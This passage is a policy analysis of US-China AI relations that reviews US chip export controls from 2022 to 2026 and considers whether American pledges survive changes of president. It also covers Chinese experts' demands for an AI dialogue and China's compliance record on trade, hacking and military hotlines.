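| 7 October 2022 | Required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and presumed refusal | Biden | Tightening | Within |
| 17 October 2023 | Changed the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed around the first rule | Biden | Tightening | Within |
| 13 January 2025 | Put a licensing rule for advanced chips into effect worldwide | Biden | Tightening | Within |
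| April 2025 | Required a licence for Nvidia's H20, which stopped sales | Trump | Tightening | Between |
| 13 May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the worldwide rule | Trump | Loosening, mainly for other countries | Between |
| July–August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Trump | Loosening | Within |
| 30 September 2025 | Extended controls to affiliates of listed firms | Trump | Tightening | Within |
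| 10 November 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule for a year | Trump | Loosening | Within |
| 8 December 2025 | Decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, under a rule issued in January 2026 | Trump | Loosening | Between |
| May 2026 | Acted against chip purchases by Chinese firms' overseas units | Trump | Tightening | Within |
| 16 November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips in other countries | Trump | Tightening | Within |

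The Commerce Department measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance, a score that combines its speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by selling modified chips in China that had slower chip-to-chip connections. The 2023 rule restricted those chips too and set a main limit of 4,800 on the score. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a score of about 2,400.

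The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would license them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the change to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, and Nvidia agreed in August to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Chen's claim that Washington will not compromise on export controls is too strong, since it had already compromised on the H20.

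### Eighteen months of a rule nobody enforced

The Biden administration issued the worldwide licensing rule in its last week. The rule divided countries into three tiers and also covered the weights of the most advanced models, which are the learned numbers that a model runs on. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, as GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) pointed out. (GAO is the audit office of Congress.)

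Commerce sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It rescinded most of the Biden rule in November 2026. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, had asked the audit office to examine the press release, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The office concluded that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress as a rule.

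China gained less from this than other countries did, because the rule mainly affected countries that had been able to buy chips more freely. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, noted that Commerce issued new guidance at the same time, focused more narrowly on China's access. But the episode adds to the risk of relying on any American promise based on domestic rules, because officials can stop applying a rule by press release without changing its text.

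### The affiliates rule and the H200

The suspension of the affiliates rule is the closest thing in this sequence to a promise from Washington to Beijing. Commerce keeps a list of foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. In September 2025, the rule extended that restriction to any company at least half owned by listed firms, which would have covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Six weeks later, Commerce suspended the rule as part of a trade truce between Trump and Xi. The suspension is due to end on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

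The Trump administration kept that promise for the full year. It then extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The extended trade truce ends on the same day. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Each government can restore its restrictions if the other does, which probably helps explain why this pledge has lasted.

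The H200 decision was a larger concession. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times as much as the H20. The rule that followed, in Federal Register (2026), covers chips that score below 21,000 and were already on sale in the United States. Officials now judge applications for these chips case by case, where they had previously presumed refusal, provided that the seller meets several conditions:

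- Its shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay any order from an American customer.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, though it can do so by sampling.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must name any remote users based in China or certain other countries.

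Case-by-case review is weak permission, because officials can refuse every application without changing the rule. The rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations outside China. The number of H200s that reached China depended partly on what Beijing let its companies buy.

### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally get around the ban on buying the best chips by renting them by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In May, the month Trump visited Beijing, Washington had moved against a related gap involving Chinese firms' overseas units (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, 2026). In early June, Commerce Ministry spokeswoman He Yongqian urged Washington to stop its "discriminatory measures", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*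 (2026).

The November rule mostly stops Chinese companies from renting advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. That is roughly 760 H200s, while leading laboratories train models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Data centres that already provide this much must obtain a licence within 90 days. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. Systems that online retailers and social media companies use are exempt from the new restrictions.

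Commerce filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so Commerce may still change the details.

### What the count supports

Seven of the eleven steps in the table tightened the controls and four loosened them. In eight, an administration changed or added to its own policy, and in three it changed something that came from the previous president. Lifting the H200 ban arguably belongs in the first group, which would make the split nine to two, because Trump's officials had enforced the ban for more than ten months before lifting it. The table leaves out some smaller measures, such as the limits on chip-design software that Trump's officials imposed and lifted in mid-2025, but adding them would only increase the first group's share.

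On timing, the count supports the view that elections matter little, but it is a weak test because the four years include only one change of president. How Trump treated Biden's policies in his first months is better evidence. He left the controls of 2022 and 2023 in place, barred a chip that Biden had allowed, and shelved a rule that mostly concerned other countries. None of this looks like a new president undoing a rival's policy towards China.

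The direction of the changes fits the view less well. All three of Biden's steps tightened the controls, while four of Trump's eight tightened them and four loosened them. The Trump administration also undid its own restrictions twice, on the H20 and on affiliates. Two parties equally determined to contain China would not produce that record. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that most of Congress and the last Democratic president wanted steady restriction, while Trump imposes restrictions and sometimes trades them away.

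Morrison Foerster's lawyers, who advise companies on these rules, still see a clear trend. They write that Commerce has expanded the controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

### New restrictions after the Washington summit

An American pledge can lose its value to China without being reversed if Washington adds new restrictions. By 20 October, within weeks of the September summit, the United States had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies and had sanctioned other Chinese firms over the alleged theft of trade secrets. China's Commerce Ministry objected to both measures and asked Washington to carry out what the two presidents had agreed and to "make good use of" the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

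The ministry responded to the November chip rule in similar terms. It accused Washington of departing from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (*US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). He also said it ran counter to the "common understandings between the two countries" (Deccan Chronicle, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026).

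These officials did not identify a specific promise that Washington had broken, and the September texts on AI contain no promises about chips. Their complaint is about the spirit of the summit. It is legally weak but may still be sincere, since Beijing could reasonably have expected a warmer relationship to bring fewer new restrictions, or at least a pause.

Officials in Beijing have at least three ways to explain the November rule, and each implies something different about later pledges. One is that the rule could be settled policy. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Commerce took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also runs the Treasury. This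 is the best evidence for the containment view, because it makes the rule hard to blame on hawks outside the negotiations.

The rule could also be a product of infighting. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing attribute the latest restrictions to divisions inside the administration. She thinks this gives them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump himself. The rule could instead be leverage, since Trump often threatens or restricts Chinese access to technology before he meets Xi, according to the Reuters report. In that case, Washington might later trade it away, as it did the ban on the H20.

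Xi's conduct in Shenzhen suggests that he does not fully accept the containment view. He broke with decades of practice by meeting Trump at the airport, although Washington had issued the rule only two days earlier. This effort makes sense only if he believes a president's wishes can change policy. Trump encouraged that belief when he told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Bessent and Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the restrictions, were sitting beside Trump. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

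### If the view is right

If both parties will keep restricting China, a friendlier election result would not make an American pledge safer. It is also unclear which result Beijing should consider friendlier. The Democratic president tightened the chip controls every time he changed them, and the Democratic victory in November may add to the pressure for tighter controls. An article on China-US Focus, a website based in Hong Kong, noted that in April members of both chambers had introduced some of the strictest chip bills yet. It predicted that a more assertive Congress would push "confrontational legislation" after the midterms. China would therefore gain little by delaying an AI agreement until after the 2028 election in the hope of a more reliable partner.

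Giving AI commitments a stronger legal form would also help less. A treaty on AI safety would not stop the Commerce Department from issuing a new chip rule unless the treaty covered chips. A treaty that did cover chips would need the support of two thirds of the Senate, and on this view senators of both parties want the restrictions.

On this view, the September commitments are also at risk from the first week, rather than mainly in January 2029, when the next administration takes office. The ban on Chinese AI in American agencies came less than a month after the summit. A Chinese negotiator who held this view would care less about who wins in 2028 than about getting any American concession at the same time as China makes its own.

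This view is more encouraging about AI safety than its holders seem to notice. If both parties agree on competing with China, neither has much reason to scrap the incident channel, because it doesn't interfere with that competition. The pledges at risk would be those that ease restrictions, including any deal that traded chips for safety measures.

Like Amanda Hsiao, Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* links what China is willing to offer to its expectation of lasting competition. It says Chinese leaders expect the competition to continue "regardless of any rhetorical softening by Trump" and want to keep relations calm while conceding as little as possible. This is an American think tank's interpretation, and the article also attributes China's caution to Xi's focus on domestic priorities. But if the interpretation is correct, China would offer little for an AI agreement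 even if Trump had ten years left in office.

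## The view that a short-lived agreement is still worth having

Some people in Beijing expect the next American president to be harder to deal with than Trump, so they think China should get what it can before Trump leaves office. Shen Weizhong, a former Foreign Ministry official now at the Global Governance Institution, a Beijing think tank, made this case to Reuters two days after the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. He said the Chinese were "very realistic" that a new president might be very different, but that two more years of stability would already be good for China and would leave it better prepared for "a final showdown on Taiwan or maybe another trade war" (AsiaOne, *Trump's political humbling signals short-term gain, long-term pain for China*, 2026).

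Shen shares Da Wei's doubts about American steadiness but treats January 2029 as a deadline, while others see it as a reason to hold back. Shen was discussing the whole US-China relationship and did not mention AI. By the same reasoning, though, an AI agreement that the next president will drop can be worth signing if China gets enough out of it first.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections. A president's party had lost both houses in only four other midterms since the Second World War. By 6 November, Democrats and two allied independents had 54 of the 100 Senate seats, with two races undecided, and 253 of the 435 House seats, with 25 undecided, according to Beijing News' *中期选举遭重创，特朗普要成“否决先生”？* (2026). That is well short of the two thirds of each house needed to override a veto. The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027.

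Democrats will then chair the committees, control much of the negotiation over federal spending and decide in the Senate whether to confirm Trump's nominees, as Council on Foreign Relations experts said in China Daily's *Democratic wave reshapes Washington, but policy shifts remain uncertain* (2026). The House majority must choose in January whether to renew its select committee on China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*.

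Wang Hao, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, told Phoenix New Media in *美国中期选举共和党败选 学者：特朗普党内优势仍无人可替代* (2026) that Congress has basically no direct means of intervening in foreign policy and that Trump will probably look to diplomacy for his legacy.

Wang underrates Congress a little. Members can attach measures on China to bills that a president badly wants to sign, as they did in December 2025, when the annual defence act put limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies into law. The Asia Group found that few of the tough proposals on China in 2025 became law, partly because the Republican majority in the House was narrow. The Democrats will have a much wider majority.

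Congress has also tried to stop a dialogue with China, in 2011, by barring the White House science office from spending anything on bilateral cooperation. The office's director met Chinese officials that May anyway, and the Justice Department argued that Congress could not use its spending power to prevent diplomacy. The congressional audit office concluded that the science office had broken the law, and Congress cut its budget by about a third. A hostile Congress could make things similarly difficult for the officials who run the AI dialogue, though it would struggle to end the dialogue. It also has no practical way to make an unwilling president hold a meeting.

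The Chinese government said little about the result. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, called the elections "a domestic affair" and said China was ready to carry out what the two presidents had agreed to.

Wu Xinbo of Fudan, who advises the ministry, told Reuters that Trump might now be even less willing to upset a stable relationship with China. He added in Hürriyet Daily News' *What the US midterms mean for ties with China* that Trump would have a weaker "tariff card" if Democrats limited his use of duties. But Wu warned that Congress might force Trump to resume arms sales to Taiwan in 2027, which would undermine the stability that China wants. Trump has held back a $14 billion package and called it a bargaining chip. Shen called the sales "risk number one". Drew Thompson of the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore said in the same article that Trump could veto a bill requiring the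 sale "or simply ignore it".

If Wu is right about tariffs, this is a fairly good time for China to ask Trump for something, though it could ask for too much. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, doubts that defeat will humble Trump. He says in *Where China sees the danger in a wounded Trump* (Feng, 2026) that having less room to act at home could produce "even bolder executive action abroad".

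Even two years of stability are far from assured. The same officials manage the trade truce and the AI dialogue, so if the truce lapses in January 2027, the dialogue would probably stop too, two years before Trump's term ends.

### Whom Beijing expects in January 2029

Chinese analysts disagree about what kind of president will follow Trump. Wang Hao expects Republican candidates to keep Trump's right-wing populism while distancing themselves from unpopular decisions such as the war with Iran. Zhao Zhijiang, a researcher at the Beijing think tank Anbound, also thinks Trump's movement may outlast him, because younger Republicans are taking it up (South China Morning Post, *Could a midterm defeat tame Trump?*, 2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said the contest to succeed Trump might now begin early (Guancha, *美国中期选举，对中国有何影响？*, 2026).

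A Republican who copies Trump's politics might not be as friendly to Xi. AsiaOne reports that analysts regard Marco Rubio, a possible candidate, as more hawkish on China.

A Democratic president could be anything from another Biden to a member of the party's left. Global Times' *美国政治大地震！他捕捉到一个涉及中国的重要信号* (2026) was hopeful, citing an article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* as evidence that progressive Democrats want to work with China on climate change and AI governance. Meng Weizhan, an associate professor at Fudan, was less hopeful in Guancha's *“民主社会主义”崛起，能撬动美国对华政策吗？* (2026). He agreed that the Democratic left opposes containment, but said no political force in the United States would relax the restrictions on technology and trade.

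When Biden took office in January 2021, officials in Beijing expected him to roll back Trump's hard-line policies, according to Feng, but he kept them. That mistake makes Shen's advice look sensible, because if nobody in Beijing can predict the next president, waiting for a better one is risky, while Trump is at least a president they know. The mistake is a much weaker reason to make large concessions to Trump for an agreement his successor may cancel.

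Patricia Kim of the Brookings Institution expects China to keep cultivating Trump through meetings with Xi because that is "the least costly way to manage relations with Washington".

### What China could gain before then

Protection against an accident is the benefit that depends least on how long an agreement lasts. A warning line can prevent a disaster in 2027 even if it is shut down in 2029. Both governments had a scare of this kind in the last months of Trump's first term. Beijing feared that he might order a military strike to rally support before the 2020 election, and General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. According to Feng, Milley did so without Trump's knowledge. An incident involving AI could cause similar confusion, especially if each government suspected the other of causing it deliberately.

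A direct telephone line helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though the two militaries had had a direct line for fifteen years. For the AI channel, having staff and agreed procedures in the next few months therefore matters more than a promise about 2029.

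Chinese companies also benefit from each month without new tariffs or tighter controls, and a later reversal by Washington does not undo that benefit. Meng made a related point about Trump's remaining powers, according to the South China Morning Post, saying that a single decision on tariffs or company licences can have real consequences even if it stands for only a few months. For example, chips shipped under a licence keep working after a later president cancels the licence.

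However, the AI commitments have brought China very little relief, as the November chip rule showed. Most of the relief it does have comes from the trade truce. An AI agreement may help keep the wider relationship calm, but it would be hard to show that it has prevented any American restrictions so far.

Shen had **time to build** in mind, and China can keep most of what it builds. A chip factory that opens in 2028 will outlast the agreement. New trading partners will too, and some Chinese and Western analysts told Reuters that Beijing could use the next two years to find them. Xi has also used the calm to steady the economy and purge the military a year before his leadership comes up for renewal, according to *China has a lot riding on Trump's GOP in the midterms* (Feng, 2026).

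In AI, though, American laboratories get the same two years, with freer access to the best chips. A short agreement helps China only if China would gain ground while it lasts or lose more ground without it. The second seems more likely to hold for chips, since tighter controls on manufacturing equipment would hurt Chinese factories most while they are still learning to do without that equipment.

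China's standing abroad may even improve if Washington ends the agreement early. Since July 2025, China has been campaigning for a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. A joint text with the United States would support China's claim to be a responsible power in AI, and an American exit would let Chinese diplomats present their country as the one that kept its word. China therefore has some reason to prefer a text that looks good over one that works, and a reason to avoid being the side that leaves.

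**A precedent** for the next president is the only one of the five benefits that requires something to survive the handover. The agreement need not survive intact, because a successor who finds trained staff and a working procedure may keep them under another name. The military telephone link is encouraging here, because every president since George W. Bush, whose administration agreed to it in 2008, has kept it even though it has often been of little use. Biden's first months are less encouraging for China, because the arrangements he kept from Trump were restrictions. New presidents seem readier to keep arrangements that require nothing of them, or that hurt China, than to keep favours to it.

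Congress might slightly improve the dialogue's chances of outlasting Trump's term. China Daily reported that Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, saw potential for members of Congress to support coordination with China on AI safety. Support from Democrats during Trump's term would make the dialogue look less like his personal project if a Democrat succeeds him.

### Does preparing for the end bring it closer?

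An obvious weakness of buying time is that Americans can hear Shen explain the policy. Anyone in Washington who believes that China uses periods of calm to prepare for a war over Taiwan could now quote a former Chinese diplomat in support. If the next two years will make China stronger, Americans who expect a confrontation have a reason to tighten controls today, which would cut short the calm China needs to prepare. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one side's precautions look like threats to the other, which then takes precautions of its own.

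The danger is greatest over Taiwan. Neil Shearing, chief economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, wrote after the election that China could use the rest of Trump's term to increase pressure on the island, particularly if it judged that Trump would agree not to intervene. More pressure would give Congress a strong argument for the arms package, and so make Wu's main fear more likely to come true.

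Preparation by itself is less provocative. China has been trying to make its own advanced chips for more than a decade, and American officials would assume it was still trying with or without an AI agreement. The United States also wants time to prepare. Bessent said in November 2025 that it would move at "warp speed" over the next year or two to escape its dependence on Chinese rare earths, the metals China restricted during the trade war. The trade truce has lasted more than a year while each government has openly worked to depend less on the other, though it may become fragile once one of them succeeds.

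The best answer for people who share Shen's view is that Chinese strength keeps an American president to a deal. Wang Hao argues that China's power and its ability to retaliate force Trump to weigh the consequences of tough action. Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, makes the same argument more bluntly in *胡锡进：输掉中期选举后，中美关系仍将维持平稳* (2026). He says the present balance is the result of a contest of strength, and that infighting in Washington will not give the US new tools for coercing China. Both men were explaining why they expected relations to stay steady after the midterms. But if they are right, China would make its agreements with Washington less secure by ceasing to prepare, because the next president could abandon them without consequences.

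This argument is persuasive for the trade truce, where each government can reimpose the measures it suspended. It fits the AI dialogue poorly because China has no obvious way to punish a president who stops sending officials to meetings, and cutting off rare earths over that would be foolish.

The answer has a serious problem when an agreement limits what laboratories may train. China's ability to resume training quickly, with chips and staff held ready, is what would deter an American president from quitting such an agreement. American inspectors would take the same chips and staff as evidence that China was planning to cheat. China could keep less in reserve to reassure them, but would then lose more if the next president quit.

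China could use the two years to prepare in ways that would give Washington little reason for alarm, such as building its own capacity to test advanced models and respond to AI accidents. It would need that capacity with or without an agreement. A Chinese testing body would also give the next administration technically competent counterparts, which the American delegation in Geneva did not find in 2024.

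## The view that the doubt is overstated or used in bargaining

Sceptics reply that American policy on AI and China changes less between presidents than the Paris and Iran cases suggest. They add that complaining about American unreliability helps China bargain, and that China has allegedly broken promises of its own. No single writer makes the whole case, and some of the best material for it comes from Chinese scholars.

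### How steady American policy has been

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) states the continuity argument most clearly. The paper compares 44 policy and company documents from the two countries to find subjects the governments might usefully discuss. As background, it argues that Trump's first administration, Biden's and Trump's second shared three aims: shaping international technical standards, keeping China from getting advanced chips, and talking to Beijing about the most critical matters. It considers the change in vocabulary the most notable difference. Trump's officials avoided the word "safety", and Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

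When the two governments had held no AI talks since Geneva, Siddiqui and colleagues predicted that Washington would keep pursuing diplomatic channels with Beijing, and in 2026 it did. Even the change in vocabulary has partly reversed, since Trump issued an order on AI security in June and agreed to the incident channel in September. On standards, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University points out in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that the American AI Action Plan of 2025 proposes exporting a full set of American hardware, models and standards to allies. The record on chips is less consistent, because Trump has loosened the controls about as often as he has tightened them.

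Cai describes differences between the three administrations but calls the continuities "equally striking". She says Trump's revocation of Biden's AI orders "in no sense represents a relaxation" of technological competition with China.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua is more hopeful. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, both governments said they would continue advancing cooperation on AI. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) concluded that Washington recognises the need to engage China on AI whichever party is in power. A statement after one summit is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the agreements that followed in May and September strengthened the case. Sun also works at the centre that runs the unofficial AI talks, so he is closer to the subject than most of the scholars who complain about American elections.

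People who share the Chinese doubt can reasonably reply that the three administrations had only two presidents, so part of the continuity comes from Trump keeping to his own earlier positions. Only the comparisons between Trump and Biden are independent. The AI talks with China also stopped for two years around the second handover.

Siddiqui and colleagues finished their analysis in June 2024, and Biden's executive order on AI was among the richest American documents in their collection. Trump revoked the order before the paper came out, so they had to add a note about the revocation, which is awkward for a paper that argues for continuity.

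A more basic reply is that continuity in American aims doesn't give China the continuity it needs in American promises. Washington can want talks with Beijing for ten years and still break every specific commitment it makes in them. Some of the continuity is also bad for China. Wang Honggang and Jiang Ping (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describe Trump's China strategy in *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹* as a continuation and upgrade of the two before it, but the continuity they see is in competition. Cai says that Trump's second administration leaves much more to executive discretion than Biden's did, and is more inclined to make commercial and political deals. Concessions made that way are easy to withdraw.

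The continuity argument is therefore fairly strong for talks and warnings about accidents, which both presidents agreed to, but it offers little evidence about limits on American laboratories, which neither president offered China. An essay published in May by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy suggests one reason modest arrangements might last. It argues that whether any deal survives will depend on whether it serves both countries' interests, and that one-sided deals may provoke a backlash. It recommends gradual progress on less sensitive subjects over "big, flashy deals". This advice is sensible, but it supports much of the Chinese case, because an agreement that required real sacrifices from AI companies would be both ambitious and sensitive.

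### What Chinese experts asked for in May 2026

Sceptics conclude that China would complain about American elections whether or not its officials were worried about them, because the complaint may help it in bargaining. If a Chinese negotiator says that the next American president will tear up the agreement, the Americans might offer to make their concessions first or accept a smaller contribution from China. The complaint is easy to make, and Americans can hardly dismiss it when their own scholars say the same thing.

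Some American hawks suspect the whole Chinese approach to AI talks. In their view, China joins the talks mainly to delay the separation of the two countries' technology industries and to buy time to catch up, according to CGAIG's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). (CGAIG is a centre for AI governance at Fudan University, so this is a Chinese summary of an American argument.)

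Several Chinese experts explained what they wanted from an AI dialogue during the week of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and their requests offer a test of the bargaining argument. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, summarised the views of four of them. They asked for narrow subjects, equal treatment and a role for other countries, but not for an agreement that would survive the next American election.

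The original articles mostly confirm this. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao called a "profound deficit of trust" the main obstacle and attributed it to strategic suspicion and poor communication. She proposed exchanges on safety testing, exercises that simulate AI failures, shared definitions and a way to communicate about incidents. She cited the Cold War hotlines and arms control agreements as precedents but did not discuss how long they lasted.

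A day later, Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, asked Washington for "a shift in mindset". She wrote that treating China only as a rival might produce a domestic consensus in the United States but would leave less room for cooperation. She was objecting to American consensus, which is nearly the opposite of objecting to polarisation. By September she was asking more specifically that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington's November chip rule went against that advice.

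The most useful article for judging what China might refuse to put into an agreement is by Cai (2026), in *Shared safety responsibility*. She set out three principles:

- **Reciprocity:** the two countries could exchange testing methods and reports of safety incidents, but neither should write the standards and then inspect the other.
- **Boundaries:** talks should cover high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and AI in nuclear command, without becoming an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.
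- **Openness:** developing countries should help make the rules.

Cai also rejected "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters", arguing that safety evaluation could become a pretext for them. An agreement to limit advanced AI might well need such inspections, and accepting them would be among the biggest concessions China could make. Cai would presumably still object even if every future American president were certain to honour the agreement.

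The fourth text came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under the Ministry of State Security. According to AI Safety in China, it argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective AI governance. CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026) does discuss American reliability in general. It quotes the American foreign policy scholar Richard Haass, who argues that the United States has begun to turn away from the international order it built.

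Official statements were similar. In Xinhua's report, the Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue without attaching conditions. *A new vision of China-U.S. relations* (Teng, 2026) reports that China's formula for the whole relationship includes "lasting stability with expectable peace". But that phrase covers everything from trade to Taiwan, and it sets no standard that a particular agreement could fail to meet.

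The clearest exception is the article CGAIG published on 17 May. Its four contributors warned that "political fragmentation in the U.S.", a hardline consensus on China and disagreements between American agencies could leave less room to carry out anything agreed in the dialogue. Cai is the centre's deputy director, so colleagues who presumably discuss these questions together differed over whether to mention the problem in public. The warning comes near the end of a long article, and the contributors did not ask for any safeguard.

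The near silence about elections counts against the idea that fear of the next president is the main thing holding China back from AI cooperation. It counts just as much against the sceptics' claim that China uses that fear in bargaining, because a complaint has to reach the other side to be useful. Trump's visit was an excellent opportunity to raise the fear, and hardly anyone did. Chinese officials instead complain to Washington about new restrictions, as the Commerce Ministry did in October and November.

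But these experts' silence about the 2028 election does not prove that they trust American pledges. They were asking for modest steps that would be worth having whoever wins, so they had no need to mention it. Perhaps they asked for so little because they already doubted that anything larger would last, although Xiao and Cai gave other reasons. They were also writing in English as Trump was returning to office, when speculating about his successor would have been tactless.

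Cai's interview with Guancha.cn in August is a somewhat better test, because she was addressing Chinese readers and had an easy opening to say that cooperation might not survive a change of president. The interviewer asked her to compare the three administrations, and later asked where the two countries could cooperate. She said expectations should not be too high and recommended areas in which neither country would have to open its most sensitive technology, but she did not give changes of administration as a reason.

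### China's own record

Wang and Jiang write that China's reputation for doing what it says keeps growing. American officials dispute this, usually with examples from trade, hacking and military communications.

In January 2020 China and the United States signed the "phase one" trade agreement. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over the next two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, calculated that China bought 58 per cent of the total it had promised and none of the extra $200 billion. It bought 83 per cent of the farm goods it had promised.

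China argues that the pandemic began within weeks of the signing and disrupted travel, shipping and demand. Boeing had also stopped delivering its 737 MAX, the aircraft Chinese airlines would have been most likely to buy in large numbers. Under the agreement, purchases were to be made at market prices and based on commercial considerations. In an April 2025 white paper, the Chinese government went further, claiming to have scrupulously honoured the agreement and accusing Washington of breaking its obligations. The pandemic excuses a good part of the shortfall, particularly in tourism and aircraft, but meeting 58 per cent of the purchase commitment is not full compliance.

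The dispute over hacking concerns a September 2015 understanding between Obama and Xi that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The American security firm FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and saw their successful intrusions fall from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. But the decline had begun in 2014, so the understanding cannot have caused all of it. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well outside the terms of the understanding. The following month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing commercial secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security.

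China denies that its government has ever taken part in such theft or supported it, and points to America's own extensive hacking abroad. Outsiders have difficulty settling the matter because the understanding allowed ordinary espionage. An investigator may trace stolen files to a Chinese intelligence officer without learning whether a Chinese company received them. A promise not to steal AI models for commercial purposes would be hard to verify for the same reason.

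Military hotlines are the most relevant case for the AI incident channel. China refused to take the American defence secretary's call after the balloon incident of February 2023. It had also cancelled three sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. By mid-2023 the Pentagon said that China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for senior military contacts since 2021.

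Chinese officials defend these refusals as responses to American provocation. They said that Pelosi's visit violated the one-China policy, and that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Washington had also kept sanctions on Li Shangfu, who became defence minister in March 2023, while asking to meet him. Some Chinese strategists add that a dependable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. These are understandable reasons for refusing ordinary meetings, but a warning line is most needed when the two governments are angry with each other.

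Xi was in power throughout these disputes, so China's lack of competitive elections did not prevent them. In two of the cases, the American commitment also survived a change of president. Biden kept the trade agreement, and Trump's officials agreed with their Chinese counterparts in October 2017 to keep observing the hacking understanding. An American negotiator could fairly argue that each country has reason to doubt the other.

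A defender of the Chinese doubt can accept all this, because China's lapses do not make American promises last longer. If each government expects the other to fall short, both have reason to offer less. The Chinese disputes also differ from the American exit from the Iran agreement, because China kept its commitments formally in force and argued about whether it had met them. The United States could therefore still press for better compliance. Whether this is better than open withdrawal depends on the commitment. Soybean purchases can be counted, but a government that limited its own AI laboratories could be badly harmed if its partner secretly ignored the same limits.

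### How far to trust public statements

Chinese public statements could overstate or understate Beijing's private doubts, so readers cannot correct for the bias by assuming it is always in the same direction. Officials may exaggerate American unreliability to win concessions or shift blame, but they may also keep quiet about it to avoid offending Trump or appearing to comment on American elections.

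A single Chinese institution may even word the same text differently for Chinese and foreign readers. *Lost in Translation* (Garcia, 2026) compares the Chinese and English versions of the CICIR report. The English version describes struggle as "a tool for cooperation and stability", while the Chinese version refers to seeking cooperation and stability through struggle. Garcia, who teaches at the US Army War College, thinks the difference matters because the Chinese wording presents cooperation as something China extracts by resisting pressure. On that reading, complaints about American conduct would be part of a deliberate method.

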